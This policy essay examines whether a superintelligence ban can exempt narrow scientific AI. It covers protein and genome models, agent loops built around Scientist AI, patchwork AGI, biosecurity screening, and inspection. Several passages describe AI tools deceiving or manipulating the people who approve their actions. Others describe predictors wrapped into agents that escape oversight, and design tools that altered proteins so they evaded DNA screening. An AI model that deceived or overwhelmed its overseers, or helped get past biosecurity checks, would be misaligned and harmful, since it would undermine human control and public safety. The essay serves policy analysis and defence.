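Training on human language is the clearest warning sign that a scientific model may not stay narrow. Text describes almost everything people do, including how to plan, persuade and write software, so a model that learns to predict it well picks up some of those skills. ESM3 accepts keywords for protein functions, but only from a limited list, and it can't follow instructions in ordinary English. The easiest way for its developers to change that would be to attach a language model or build on one, which would also bring general abilities. Many users would like scientific tools that take plain English, so developers face commercial pressure to add this ability.

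Breadth within a field matters less than breadth across fields. Evo 2 was trained on genomes from across the whole tree of life, and its developers call its abilities "generalist", but they mean general across biology. A lawyer might still use that word against them if a statute exempted only "narrow" systems. Performance also limited how broad the training data could be. Brixi and colleagues found that training on raw genomes of complex organisms, which are mostly DNA outside genes, gave poor results, so they concentrated on stretches in and around genes.

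With reinforcement learning, the risk depends on what the training rewards. EvolutionaryScale improved ESM3 by having it generate proteins, scoring them and training it on the results. ESM3 became better at following design prompts, and the larger versions improved the most. The process rewarded only proteins. ether0's chemistry problems also had answers that a computer could score.

A developer could instead reward a model for finding a promising treatment for a disease by any means. The model would score better by learning to search the literature, write programs, plan weeks of work and recover from mistakes, all of which are useful far outside medicine. A DNA model could hardly begin such a task, but a fine-tuned language model could, and each round of training would probably make it more capable in general, even if every task were medical. To stay within an exemption for narrow AI, a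 developer could reward only a property that a laboratory can measure, such as whether a molecule binds to its target.

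## Does the line hold when narrow systems are combined into agents?

A protein model that can only output amino-acid letters won't plan a research project, however large it is. But if a laboratory connected it to a search engine, a robot and a language model that chooses each next step, the combined system could. Connecting them takes no training, and each part may still fit the description in an exemption. A ban that exempts narrow systems and tools one by one could therefore permit a combined system that is neither narrow nor a tool.

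### The argument over tool AI

People were arguing about this well before chatbots. The best-known proposal for tool AI is in Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was reviewing the institute, a small charity that worried about advanced AI and assumed it would be an agent. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the model treaty by Scher and colleagues.

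Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. He described a tool and an agent as two short programs that both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data. The tool then explains the calculation to its user, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all software, so they could nearly always build a tool instead of an agent. This might appeal to legislators, because a law could allow the calculation and forbid only the automatic execution.

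Eliezer Yudkowsky, the charity's founder, replied that explaining is harder than it sounds. A tool has to choose which of its calculations to show the user, so it needs some standard for a good explanation. If the standard is whether the user ends up better off, the tool may meet it best by telling the user something false. Users also can't check some plans for themselves. Yudkowsky imagined a tool that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can work out by hand whether the protein will fold as predicted, so approving the plan means trusting the tool. A scientist today could check the folding with AlphaFold, but she would then be trusting a second AI system.

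Another reply from the same debate, *Tools versus agents*, describes an AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and proposes two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. If the AI were a tool, a person would read both plans and choose the cures. The human step helps a lot here because the harm is obvious from the summary. It would help much less if the harm lay in one molecule, or in step 4,000 of a plan that looked sensible overall.

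Yudkowsky also doubted that software naturally takes the form of a tool. Cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders within microseconds without asking anyone, because asking would not be worthwhile. The essayist Gwern Branwen made a similar economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, and also argued that a system that can act should learn faster than one that only studies data other people have collected, because it can choose its own experiments.

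Karnofsky had partly anticipated the point about learning. He said a tool could recommend collecting more data, and that developers could gradually let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved reliable. This is sensible in a laboratory, but it makes a statute hard to write. Removing approvals one at a time can turn a tool that needs approval 50 times a day into an agent that needs none, and no single removal marks the change. A law that exempted tools would have to specify which approvals must remain.

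General-purpose chatbots proved very useful while doing little except answering questions, as Karnofsky expected. Developers then gave the same models access to browsers and files, and permission to act, as one would expect from the economic argument.

### Services and scientists that don't act

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as a way to keep the benefits of very capable AI without building one powerful agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, summarises his view as the claim that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from coordinating many services with bounded tasks than from a single agent. This supports the case for exceptions, because it suggests that society could have most of the benefits without the agent. But if the services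 together can do what a superintelligence could do, a ban that exempts every service also exempts superintelligence.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who now leads research at the non-profit LawZero, wants to build a single system that is very intelligent but doesn't act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI. It would develop theories that explain its data and estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and "affordances" (ways of acting on the world) to escape human control, and that removing any one of these should prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI would have no goals and very few affordances.

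This resembles Aguirre's test of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but generality is not one of Bengio's three. Scientist AI would answer questions about anything, so a ban that exempted tools would allow it, but one that exempted only narrow AI would not. Allowing it would conflict with the ban's purpose, because one of the three uses Bengio and colleagues propose for it is to help people build superintelligent AI more safely.

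Scientist AI could still help with experiments by proposing the one most likely to settle which of several theories is right. People would carry it out, and the results would go into the system's data. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online forum post, objects that a system can't learn causes from correlations alone, and that a system that doesn't act will fall behind ones that do. The first objection is much weaker if people run the experiments, because the data then include the effects of deliberate interventions. The second is more serious, because every round of experiments has to wait for a person.

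The post also points out that if somebody asked how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. But somebody would still have to build the agent, and a ban could forbid that.

The most important objection to a carve-out is that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by putting it in a loop, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Suppose a user asks what a skilled chemist would do next to make a certain compound. A simple program carries out the answer, adds the result to the question, and queries the model again. The question contains the goal, the growing list of results serves as memory, and the program takes the actions. The model is unchanged and would pass any test of whether it has goals of its own.

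*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that is dangerous on its own. One assumption is that there is a reliable way to separate facts from things people have merely claimed, but the researchers only list the requirements such a method would have to meet. They don't cover deliberate misuse, and they state that their guarantees don't rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. So even if the proof were flawless, a regulator would still have to consider what people might build around the model.

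One proposed answer is to put any agency into ordinary program code that people can audit, and to have the predictor check each action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and another layer of software compares them with a safety threshold before allowing the patch. This is a good design for careful developers, but others could leave out the check, so the law would have to require it.

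### What the loop adds

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes the loop mathematically. The agent has a "context", a list of numbers that records its input and everything that happens afterwards. At each step it reads the context and either stops or requests a tool. If the tool finishes, its output is added to the context and the agent takes another step. A run is unsafe if the agent ever requests a tool on a forbidden list.

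A classic result in computer science supports the claim in the title. No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An agent could run such a program and request a forbidden tool only if the program stops. A method that could sort all agents into safe and unsafe would then also reveal which programs stop, so no such method can exist.

This limit applies to methods that have to work for every possible agent. A regulator could avoid it by restricting agents to a short list of tools that always finish and setting a maximum number of steps. Such an agent might still be too complicated to check in practice. Disconnecting the forbidden tools is a simpler precaution.

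In Anthropic's protein experiment, Claude used narrow models in a loop. The specialist models designed proteins and predicted their shapes, while Claude decided how to proceed from one step to the next. People steered the work heavily at the beginning through the task and the instructions, and later made and tested the proteins.

Better software around the model can also raise its performance a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC Prize Foundation's puzzles showed. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) makes a stronger claim about reasoning. On one measure in the CausalT5k benchmark, leading models scored at least 96% on questions about observed patterns, but only 20% to 75% on questions about what would have happened if something had been different. The paper predicts that bigger models and more training alone won't bring that gap within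 10 points, and that extra software for checking and coordinating an unchanged model should close most of it. If later tests support this prediction, a limit on training would miss an important source of progress in reasoning.

Such gains can come suddenly because the chance of a mistake adds up over many steps. Suppose a research project takes 30 steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 4% of its projects. If new software catches more of its mistakes and raises its success rate at each step to 98%, it will finish about 55%. In real projects, people and agents can often repair a mistake, but a modest improvement in the planner can still make a previously useless combination of tools useful.

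Testing the model alone would probably miss these changes. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a bare model and the same model inside an agent differ in their inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing, though it presents its evidence as preliminary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites a 750-task test by Yin and colleagues in which the design of the agent affected safety more than the choice of model. It also cites Rosser and Foerster, who improved safety by 79.4% by searching automatically for better arrangements of several agents. These studies measured harmful behaviour, not breadth of ability, but they give a regulator good reason to examine the finished system.

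### General ability spread across many agents

Tomašev and colleagues think that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear in a group of limited agents. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis". In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into an analysis that none of the agents could produce alone.

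The example is less convincing than it looks, because a single general chatbot with a search tool and a place to run code could now write the same report, and the agent that divides the work already has to understand what a financial report needs. The case for specialisation is mainly economic. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software to direct work among them. Shared standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. One such standard, the Model Context Protocol, lets AI systems connect to outside tools and data.

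They also expect the change to be hard to notice. A developer can test a single powerful model, but there may be no clear moment when a network becomes generally capable. General ability could build up gradually, or arrive quickly when somebody introduces better software for dividing up tasks. They suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across enough different fields. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the same weakness as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

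The hypothesis only partly concerns the kind of AI a ban would exempt. Tomašev and colleagues write about "sub-AGI" agents, which need not be narrow. An ordinary chatbot with poor judgement is sub-AGI, yet it can discuss almost anything. A hundred chatbots working together might plausibly become more capable than any one of them. It is much harder to see how a hundred DNA models could, because they can't read a request or describe their abilities to each other. The patchwork argument is therefore strong against exempting many small general agents and weaker against exempting scientific models that work only with their own kind of data.

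Patchwork AGI can also include people. If a group of agents sets its own objectives and hires people only for narrow jobs, such as laboratory work, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. The presence of a human is therefore a poor test for an exemption. An exemption should depend on whether a person chooses the goals and can stop the work.

### One laboratory under different rules

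Suppose a medical laboratory wants a protein that binds to a marker on cancer cells. It has a protein designer trained only on protein data, a search tool that returns published papers, and a robot that makes and tests proteins. It also has a planner, which is a general language model from before the ban with added scaffolding. The planner reads the papers, requests designs, sends the best ones to the robot and uses the results to decide what to try next. The system runs for six weeks, and a scientist checks on it every Friday.

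A government could regulate this laboratory in different ways. A rule on models might forbid training large general models but exempt scientific models. A rule on systems might forbid any system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, whatever its parts. A rule on use might permit using AI for medical research but forbid using it to develop more powerful general AI.

| Part | Rule on models | Rule on systems | Rule on use |
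|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designer | Legal, because it is narrow | Legal, because it is narrow | Legal |
| Search tool | Legal, because it isn't a large general model | Legal, because it only returns papers | Legal |
| Robot | Legal, because it isn't a large general model | Legal, because it follows instructions | Legal |
| Planner's model, before anyone adds scaffolding | Legal, but only because it predates the ban | Legal, because it only answers questions | Legal |
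| Whole laboratory | Not covered, because nobody trained anything | Depends on whether officials judge its task or its abilities | Legal while its stated purpose is medical |

The individual parts are legal under all of these rules, but difficulties arise when they are combined. The rule on models doesn't apply to the combined system, because connecting the parts requires no training. It would, however, forbid a new planner trained after the ban, even if the laboratory used it only to sort papers. This rule would be the easiest to enforce, but it would regulate how the planner was made without considering how the laboratory uses it.

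The rule on systems fails when officials have to decide where the system ends. If they judge the laboratory by its task, it is a narrow agent. Bengio and colleagues think such an agent might be safe if it can act only within its specialised field, and give operating drug-discovery robots as an example. If officials judge the laboratory by its abilities, it is not narrow, because the planner is general and a technician could give it a web browser and a credit card. The parts might also belong to different companies, with the robot at a contract laboratory and the planner on an AI company's servers. The rule would then have to specify who operates the system. The best choice is probably whoever sets the goal and connects the parts.

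The rule on use fails because an agent chooses its own intermediate steps. If the protein designer is slowing the project in the third week, the planner might write better training software and retrain the designer. The purpose is still to treat cancer, but the planner is doing machine-learning research, which Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from automating. A rule on use works better for tools, since a person chooses each step and can be held responsible for it.

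### What the repairs would cost

The government could regulate the planner directly, for example by requiring a licence for anyone who gives a general model control over tools. This is the most obvious fix because most of the generality is in the planner. It would also cover many ordinary products, including programming and flight-booking assistants. Exempting planners that can do little harm would reduce the burden, but someone would have to judge which planners qualify. People could also ignore the rule at home, using models whose weights they have already downloaded.

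A licence could require a guardrail such as Scientist AI, which would estimate the harm from each proposed action. Bengio and colleagues say the guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises. A ban on new general models might therefore prevent anyone from building an adequate guardrail for the strongest existing planners. The researchers' short-term plan avoids part of this problem by fine-tuning an existing leading model, which the treaty would allow within its limits on post-training.

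Another repair is to limit autonomy by requiring a person's approval. If the laboratory's planner requests a tool 4,000 times a week and a scientist spends two minutes on each request, reviewing them all would take about 133 hours a week, more than three full-time jobs. Reviewing only the 30 requests that involve the robot or spend money, at ten minutes each, would take five hours. The second arrangement is practical, but the planner could then run software and search the internet without approval.

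Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their actions. They also point out that safety checks take time and computation, which puts careful developers at a disadvantage. A law that applied to every developer would remove most of that disadvantage within a country, but not against developers in countries without such a law. A limit on how long an agent may work before it must stop and report would be simpler and would help against long, complicated plans, but it would also slow down harmless experiments that take weeks.

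The remaining option is to license the connections between systems. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent register a role, such as data analyst, which would determine the tools and databases it could reach. Agents in different areas could contact each other only through monitored gateways. The amount of review required depends on how the network is built. A network of 300 agents and tools has 44,850 possible pairs, too many for any authority to review one by one. If a single planner connects to 300 tools that have no links to one another, there are only 300 connections, and officials could approve whole categories, such as read-only databases of published papers.

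But some connections are much broader than others. A licence to use a structure predictor allows one kind of request, while a licence to use a web browser or run any code allows almost everything. It would make sense to exempt the narrow connections and review the broad ones closely. Even so, Tomašev and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, and that each channel for doing so is also a way for something to go wrong.

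They would also automatically limit agents whose abilities rise suddenly, for instance after a jump in scores on standard tests. This could catch a dangerous improvement early, but it would also interrupt work at a laboratory that had simply found a better method, and somebody would have to review the case before work could resume.

Requiring approval for physical actions and purchases, and a licence for broad connections, looks like the best trade-off for this laboratory. It would not affect the protein designer or the search tool, and it would take a few hours of the scientist's time each week. But it assumes that an inspector can find out what the planner has connected to, which is itself difficult.

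### Does the planner have to be general?

Some planners are very narrow. A program could have the robot test 96 proteins, estimate from the results which changes help, and choose the next 96. It could repeat this for months without any knowledge of language. Such a program is an agent, because it acts repeatedly towards a goal with little direction, but it can only choose protein sequences. Giving it a web browser would accomplish nothing, because it couldn't read a page. A carve-out could safely include most planners of this kind.

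The narrow planner would fail to adapt when something unexpected happened. If a new paper showed that the cancer marker also appeared on healthy heart cells, the program would keep improving a useless protein. If the proteins clumped together in the test tubes, it might treat the bad measurements as evidence about binding. A person could step in, or a general model could read the paper, notice the clumping and change the plan. The more of a project's decisions a laboratory hands over to software, the more likely it is to need a general planner.

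A ban on new general models would therefore limit how capable the combinations could become without anyone having to inspect every laboratory, which makes it more useful than any of the repairs alone. But it would leave the strongest existing models in place, and these can already run specialist tools for days. Better scaffolding would improve them further, as would better narrow tools, which the exemption encourages people to build. The Sanders-Casar bill would bar anyone from modifying a covered model during the pause, and Congress could tighten the limit by stating that connecting a model to new tools counts as modifying it.

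An agent also doesn't need a general planner when a computer can score its results. A program can try thousands of changes to a training algorithm, keep the ones that work and repeat the process. Such a program is as narrow as the protein program, and it doesn't need a robot. The worry about automated AI research therefore applies to narrow agents too, so an exemption should exclude those that work on AI itself.

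## Which narrow systems are dangerous enough to lose their exemption?

A program that only improves training algorithms is narrow, but exempting it would help people build what the ban forbids. A biological design tool, such as a model that designs proteins, is very unlikely to become a superintelligence, but it might help somebody make a toxin or a pathogen. Drafters have to decide whether a superintelligence ban should deal with that danger or leave it to other laws.

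### Chatbots that teach and tools that design

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two ways AI could help a bioterrorist. A chatbot may lower the skill a person needs, because it can explain a procedure in plain words and suggest why an experiment failed. A design tool may raise the limit of what an expert can do by proposing a molecule or genome that nobody had thought of. An amino-acid sequence from such a tool would be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, but it might save an experienced protein engineer months.

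A ban on new general models would limit the help that general models can give. An exemption for narrow AI would leave design tools unrestricted, even though their help may matter more for the worst outcomes. An agent can also run design tools for its user, as Claude did in Anthropic's protein experiment, so a user can get both kinds of help at once.

The best evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading chatbots. In the chatbot group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

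Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the main result is weak evidence either way. Even if chatbots had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was from a 26% reduction to a 2.6-fold increase.

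The result is reassuring about the chatbots of mid-2025, but developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. It doesn't cover trained biologists or people with years to practise. The trial also didn't test design tools, so it can't support an exemption for them.

### What design tools have done

To make a protein, a laboratory usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier, and many suppliers use software to compare each order with the sequences of known toxins and viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a Microsoft-led study published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether AI could defeat this check. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used openly available tools to produce tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs.

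The programs reliably caught the natural proteins but missed many of the altered ones. The team then worked with the software's makers to fix this, and afterwards the programs caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work.

The team used computer predictions to judge which versions were likely to work and didn't make any of them. Many might have been useless as toxins, since a protein can fold into the right shape and still do nothing. The study therefore shows that the screening had a weakness, but not that anyone could have exploited it. It is also a good argument for keeping design tools legal, because the researchers needed them to find the weakness and test the fix.

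Genome models have gone further in the laboratory. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes using models from the Evo family to design new versions of a small virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. The researchers tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. In the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors of the Sanders-Casar bill state that AI models "can create never-before-seen viruses". That is true of this experiment, but viruses that infect humans are usually more complicated, and Evo's developers had left them out of the training data.

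RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to survey the whole field in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They assessed 57 leading tools and put 13 in the highest category of concern. Eight of those 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them. The ratings rest on expert judgement of what the tools can do, not on laboratory tests of misuse, and a top rating doesn't mean a tool could produce a weapon. But the index is useful to someone drafting a ban because it separates tools within a single science. A law that treated all biological AI alike would restrict the other 44 as tightly as the 13.

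### What the controls would cost science

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report large training runs to the US government. The general threshold was 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it is now only a precedent.

The lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP would have covered ESM3, EDEN and the larger Evo 2. As a reporting rule, it imposed a fairly small burden, because a laboratory that can pay for such a training run can usually handle the paperwork. But training computation is a poor measure of biological danger. AlphaFold 2, which transformed the study of protein structure, used less than a tenth of the threshold, and many protein-design tools are far smaller than today's language models. A ban at this threshold would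 have stopped some of the largest open projects in genomics while permitting most of the tools that someone intending harm might want. The order also didn't cover biological models built by fine-tuning a chatbot if most of the chatbot's original training data was ordinary text.

Under managed access, a developer checks who a user is, and often what the user wants to do, before providing the model. This suits tools that only a few specialists need, but it may prevent other scientists from checking or building on the work. When DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* in May 2024, it offered a website with limits on use but did not release the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and DeepMind released the code six months later, for non-commercial use only. DeepMind had withheld the code partly for commercial reasons, but a biosecurity rule that restricted access would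 make results just as hard to reproduce. Such a rule would also come too late for the eight tools in RAND's highest category that are already fully open.

Withholding training data lets developers publish a model without its most dangerous knowledge. This most harms research on vaccines and antiviral drugs, since Evo 2, which was trained this way, was useless for making predictions about proteins from human viruses. The protection can also fail. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on virus data restored some of the missing predictive ability. Because that training requires data and skill, withholding still deters casual misuse, but it is less likely to deter the determined experts it most needs to stop.

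Screening DNA orders hinders research less than restricting the models would, because it only checks the step where a design becomes a physical substance. More than 100 protein designers pledged in 2024 to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. Screening causes some false alarms that staff have to review, which mostly delays people who study dangerous pathogens for good reasons. Broader screening that catches more altered proteins will probably also stop more harmless orders.

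Screening's main weakness is that a misuser can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Governments can close much of that gap by making screening compulsory, without deciding whether any particular model is narrow. For most biological design tools, compulsory screening, with managed access for the few most worrying ones, seems better than removing their exemption from a superintelligence ban. Neither measure would stop people from developing new tools, and both would be needed even without a ban.

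### Narrow systems that speed up AI research

With AI research, a narrow system's ordinary, successful use can be the problem, so controls on customers or purposes would help much less.

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor learned to search for faster ways to do this by playing a game in which each move is one step of a multiplication method. Some of its methods ran 10% to 20% faster than the usual ones on the same chips. AlphaTensor can't hold a conversation, and almost any definition would class it as narrow. Google has also used AlphaChip, another specialised system, to arrange the components of its own AI chips, though other engineers dispute how much better it is than conventional software.

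AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is harder to classify. One of Google's general Gemini models proposes changes to a computer program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the basis for further changes. In *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report that it made one important step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It also found a better way to assign jobs to computers, which recovered 0.7% of the computing power across Google's data centres. An exemption based on tasks might cover AlphaEvolve, since it only solves problems that a computer can score, but one based on components would not, because it runs on a general model.

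The gain for AI research was small. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a 1% saving equals just over three days of ordinary progress. But the saving applies to every later run that uses the improved step, and the developers can repeat the search on other parts of the training code. Google also used a general model to speed up the training of general models, which is a modest example of the feedback that worries supporters of a ban.

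A later estimate suggests much larger effects. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Anthropic's researchers work mainly with general models, so the estimate is not evidence that narrow systems have a similar effect. It also covers only well-specified tasks, where progress may be faster than in research as a whole.

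Even so, it shows why a fixed limit on training depends on controlling AI research. If AI use doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one that takes 8.1 × 10²⁵ today, compared with 9 × 10²⁴ without the speedup. This is only an illustration, because METR measured progress on tasks, not the efficiency of algorithms.

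### Why the treaty restricts research on chips and training

Article VIII of the model treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research on training methods and on the design of AI chips, but leaves application-specific work legal. A company could use AI to improve a mammogram reader, but not to find a general way of training neural networks with less computation. The rule depends on what the research would advance, so it applies even when the AI system doing the research is narrow.

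The drafters restrict training methods to keep the cap on computation effective, and chip research mainly to keep inspection workable. Scher and colleagues think governments can verify the treaty because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading developer needs thousands of them. They warn that wider access to hardware and fewer bottlenecks in its supply could make robust monitoring impossible. If a narrow design program produced a chip that did the work of four H100s, a forbidden cluster would need a quarter as many chips and be easier to hide. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would still apply, because it counts computing power, but inspectors would be looking for only four chips.

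The drafters cite independent experts whose median predictions for when AI will be able to automate its own development range from 2028 to 2033. The drafters think that after this point, AI systems doing the research could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Inspectors might not have time to notice a violation and respond.

Application-specific research is hard to identify in advance. Google researchers introduced the transformer, now the basis of general language models, in a 2017 paper on machine translation, a clearly bounded application. Under Article VIII, a translation laboratory could probably have tested better dictionaries, but an official would have had to recognise that a new network design could have uses beyond translation. The treaty's list of approved training techniques would help, but it applies only to runs above 10²² FLOP, and researchers often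 test new ideas at small scale.

Chip research has a similar overlap, since software that arranges components on an AI chip may also work for a chip in a phone or hearing aid. A rule could restrict work on chips above a stated, measurable level of performance and leave the design software unrestricted. That would be narrower than banning AI from chip design altogether, but a company could still develop its software by designing ordinary chips, then secretly use it to design restricted ones.

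### Would the precursor rule ban a biological design tool?

The Sanders-Casar bill covers both biology and AI research in its list of precursors to superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, a trait counts as a precursor if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and the text names six. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The traits include "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call reported that the list also includes the capacity to "uplift" weapons design, the trait that matters most for biology.

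None of these traits requires a system to be general, and the accounts of the bill mention no minimum size for the precursor ban. Whether the ban covers a biological design tool therefore depends mostly on what "uplift" means. It could mean helping a novice more than the internet does, which the trial with 153 participants measured, or helping an expert do any part of the work better or faster. According to Common Dreams, Casar pointed to a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, which would forbid that use but leave the tool legal.

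| System | "Uplift" means helping novices | "Uplift" means helping experts at all | Ban only on use for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| AlphaFold | Very probably legal | Probably banned | Legal |
| Evo 2 | Probably legal | Probably banned | Legal |
| Open protein-design tool | Probably legal | Probably banned | Legal |
| Chatbot of mid-2025 | Unclear from the trial | Probably banned | Legal |

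A law against any assistance would forbid AlphaFold, the best-known example of beneficial narrow AI, because it helps experts understand almost any protein, including toxins. A judge would probably avoid this absurd result by choosing a narrower meaning, such as a substantial improvement on what the expert could do with other tools. Officials would still have to decide how much improvement is substantial, and whether to compare the tool with a search engine or with last year's protein model.

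A developer could also argue that a biological tool lacks a precursor characteristic because designing proteins could not "lead to" superintelligence. This argument makes scientific sense but is weaker legally, since Reason presents the six traits as part of the definition itself. If Congress lists weapons uplift as a precursor, a court will probably accept that it is one. The bill would therefore most likely ban a design tool that substantially helps experts make biological weapons, however narrow the tool is, and leave most other biological AI alone.

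That may be what the sponsors want. In Orlando Advocate, Casar lists the capacity to develop biochemical weapons among "other dangerous AI capabilities" that the bill would halt. The phrase sensibly treats weapons as a danger separate from superintelligence. Calling the same capacity a "precursor" obscures that distinction and leaves biologists unable to tell which tools the law covers.

The ban on possession could also outlaw defensive research. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues had to possess tools that could alter dangerous proteins in order to repair the screening software. If those tools met the definition of uplift, the team's work would have been illegal unless the bill exempted defensive research. The ban on funding could affect a charity that paid for such work. According to Tom's Guide, individuals who violate the law recklessly could face prison, so a university biologist who kept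 a design tool after reading a warning about its misuse might reasonably worry about being prosecuted.

An explicit exception for authorised defensive work would fix much of this. Congress could also remove weapons uplift from the definition of a precursor and regulate it in a separate biosecurity law, with compulsory DNA screening and licensed access to the most dangerous tools. The government could then adjust the biosecurity rules as evidence changed without amending the definition of superintelligence.

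### Where the AI-research trait would draw the line

The precursor rule fits AI research better, because a system that automates AI research could plausibly lead to superintelligence. The rule's wording is still uncertain, but AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time would not "greatly accelerate" research by any ordinary standard. AlphaTensor and AlphaChip would probably also fall outside the rule, since each improves one component of a process that people still run.

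Reason argues that the bill would already outlaw the leading general models, because its sponsors claim these models can automate research and the definition doesn't qualify "automate" with a word like "greatly". This criticism of the drafting is fair, but it relies heavily on a press release. A court could read "automate the process" as doing the whole process without people, and METR's estimate of faster progress doesn't show that any model can do that. If the court held that automating one step was enough, the rule would cover the simple programs researchers have used for years to try different settings for a training run.

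Congress could avoid this by forbidding any system that, with no person choosing the experiments, cuts the computation needed to train a general model by more than a stated percentage. Officials could test this more easily than a "capacity to automate", though developers would have to disclose their training methods. The rule would cover a narrow program that found a major improvement but not one that did routine tuning. However, small savings can add up. Seventy successive savings of 1% would halve the computation needed, so the limit would have to apply to cumulative gains over a year.

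Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement for the new Congress, telling an interviewer that it would be a priority and might attract some Republican support. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. In Common Dreams, Casar described the process as AI models building better versions of themselves, which might not cover a separate program that finds better training methods for another company's model. Unless a skinny bill covered systems that improve other AI, a developer could avoid it by keeping the research program separate from the model that benefits.

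## How could an inspector check that an exempted system is still narrow?

A condition on an exemption, such as "trained only on protein data" or "does no research on AI", is useful only if someone can check whether a developer meets it. For the hypothetical university that trains a protein-structure predictor with 10²³ FLOP, an inspector could study the plans and data before training, check the training run, test the finished model, and inspect it again after other people have started using it. The evidence is strongest early on and weakens after release, when people can change the system quickly and with little computing power.

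### Before training

Under the model treaty, the university would need American and Chinese inspectors to approve its run, and would have to estimate beforehand how many FLOP the run would take. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body's staff examine all the training data, but only under supervision and with their access logged, because the data can include patients' records or trade secrets. During the run, the technical body could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model, and could pause the run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

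The training data would be the best evidence that a system is narrow. Protein sequences are mostly written with 20 letters, so a simple program could scan billions of entries and flag anything unusual. A determined cheat could evade the scan by disguising ordinary text, for example as DNA. DNA has four letters, and groups of three allow 64 combinations, enough for the alphabet, the digits and punctuation. An inspector could therefore also compare a random sample of entries with public databases, where many real sequences have known relatives but disguised text would have none.

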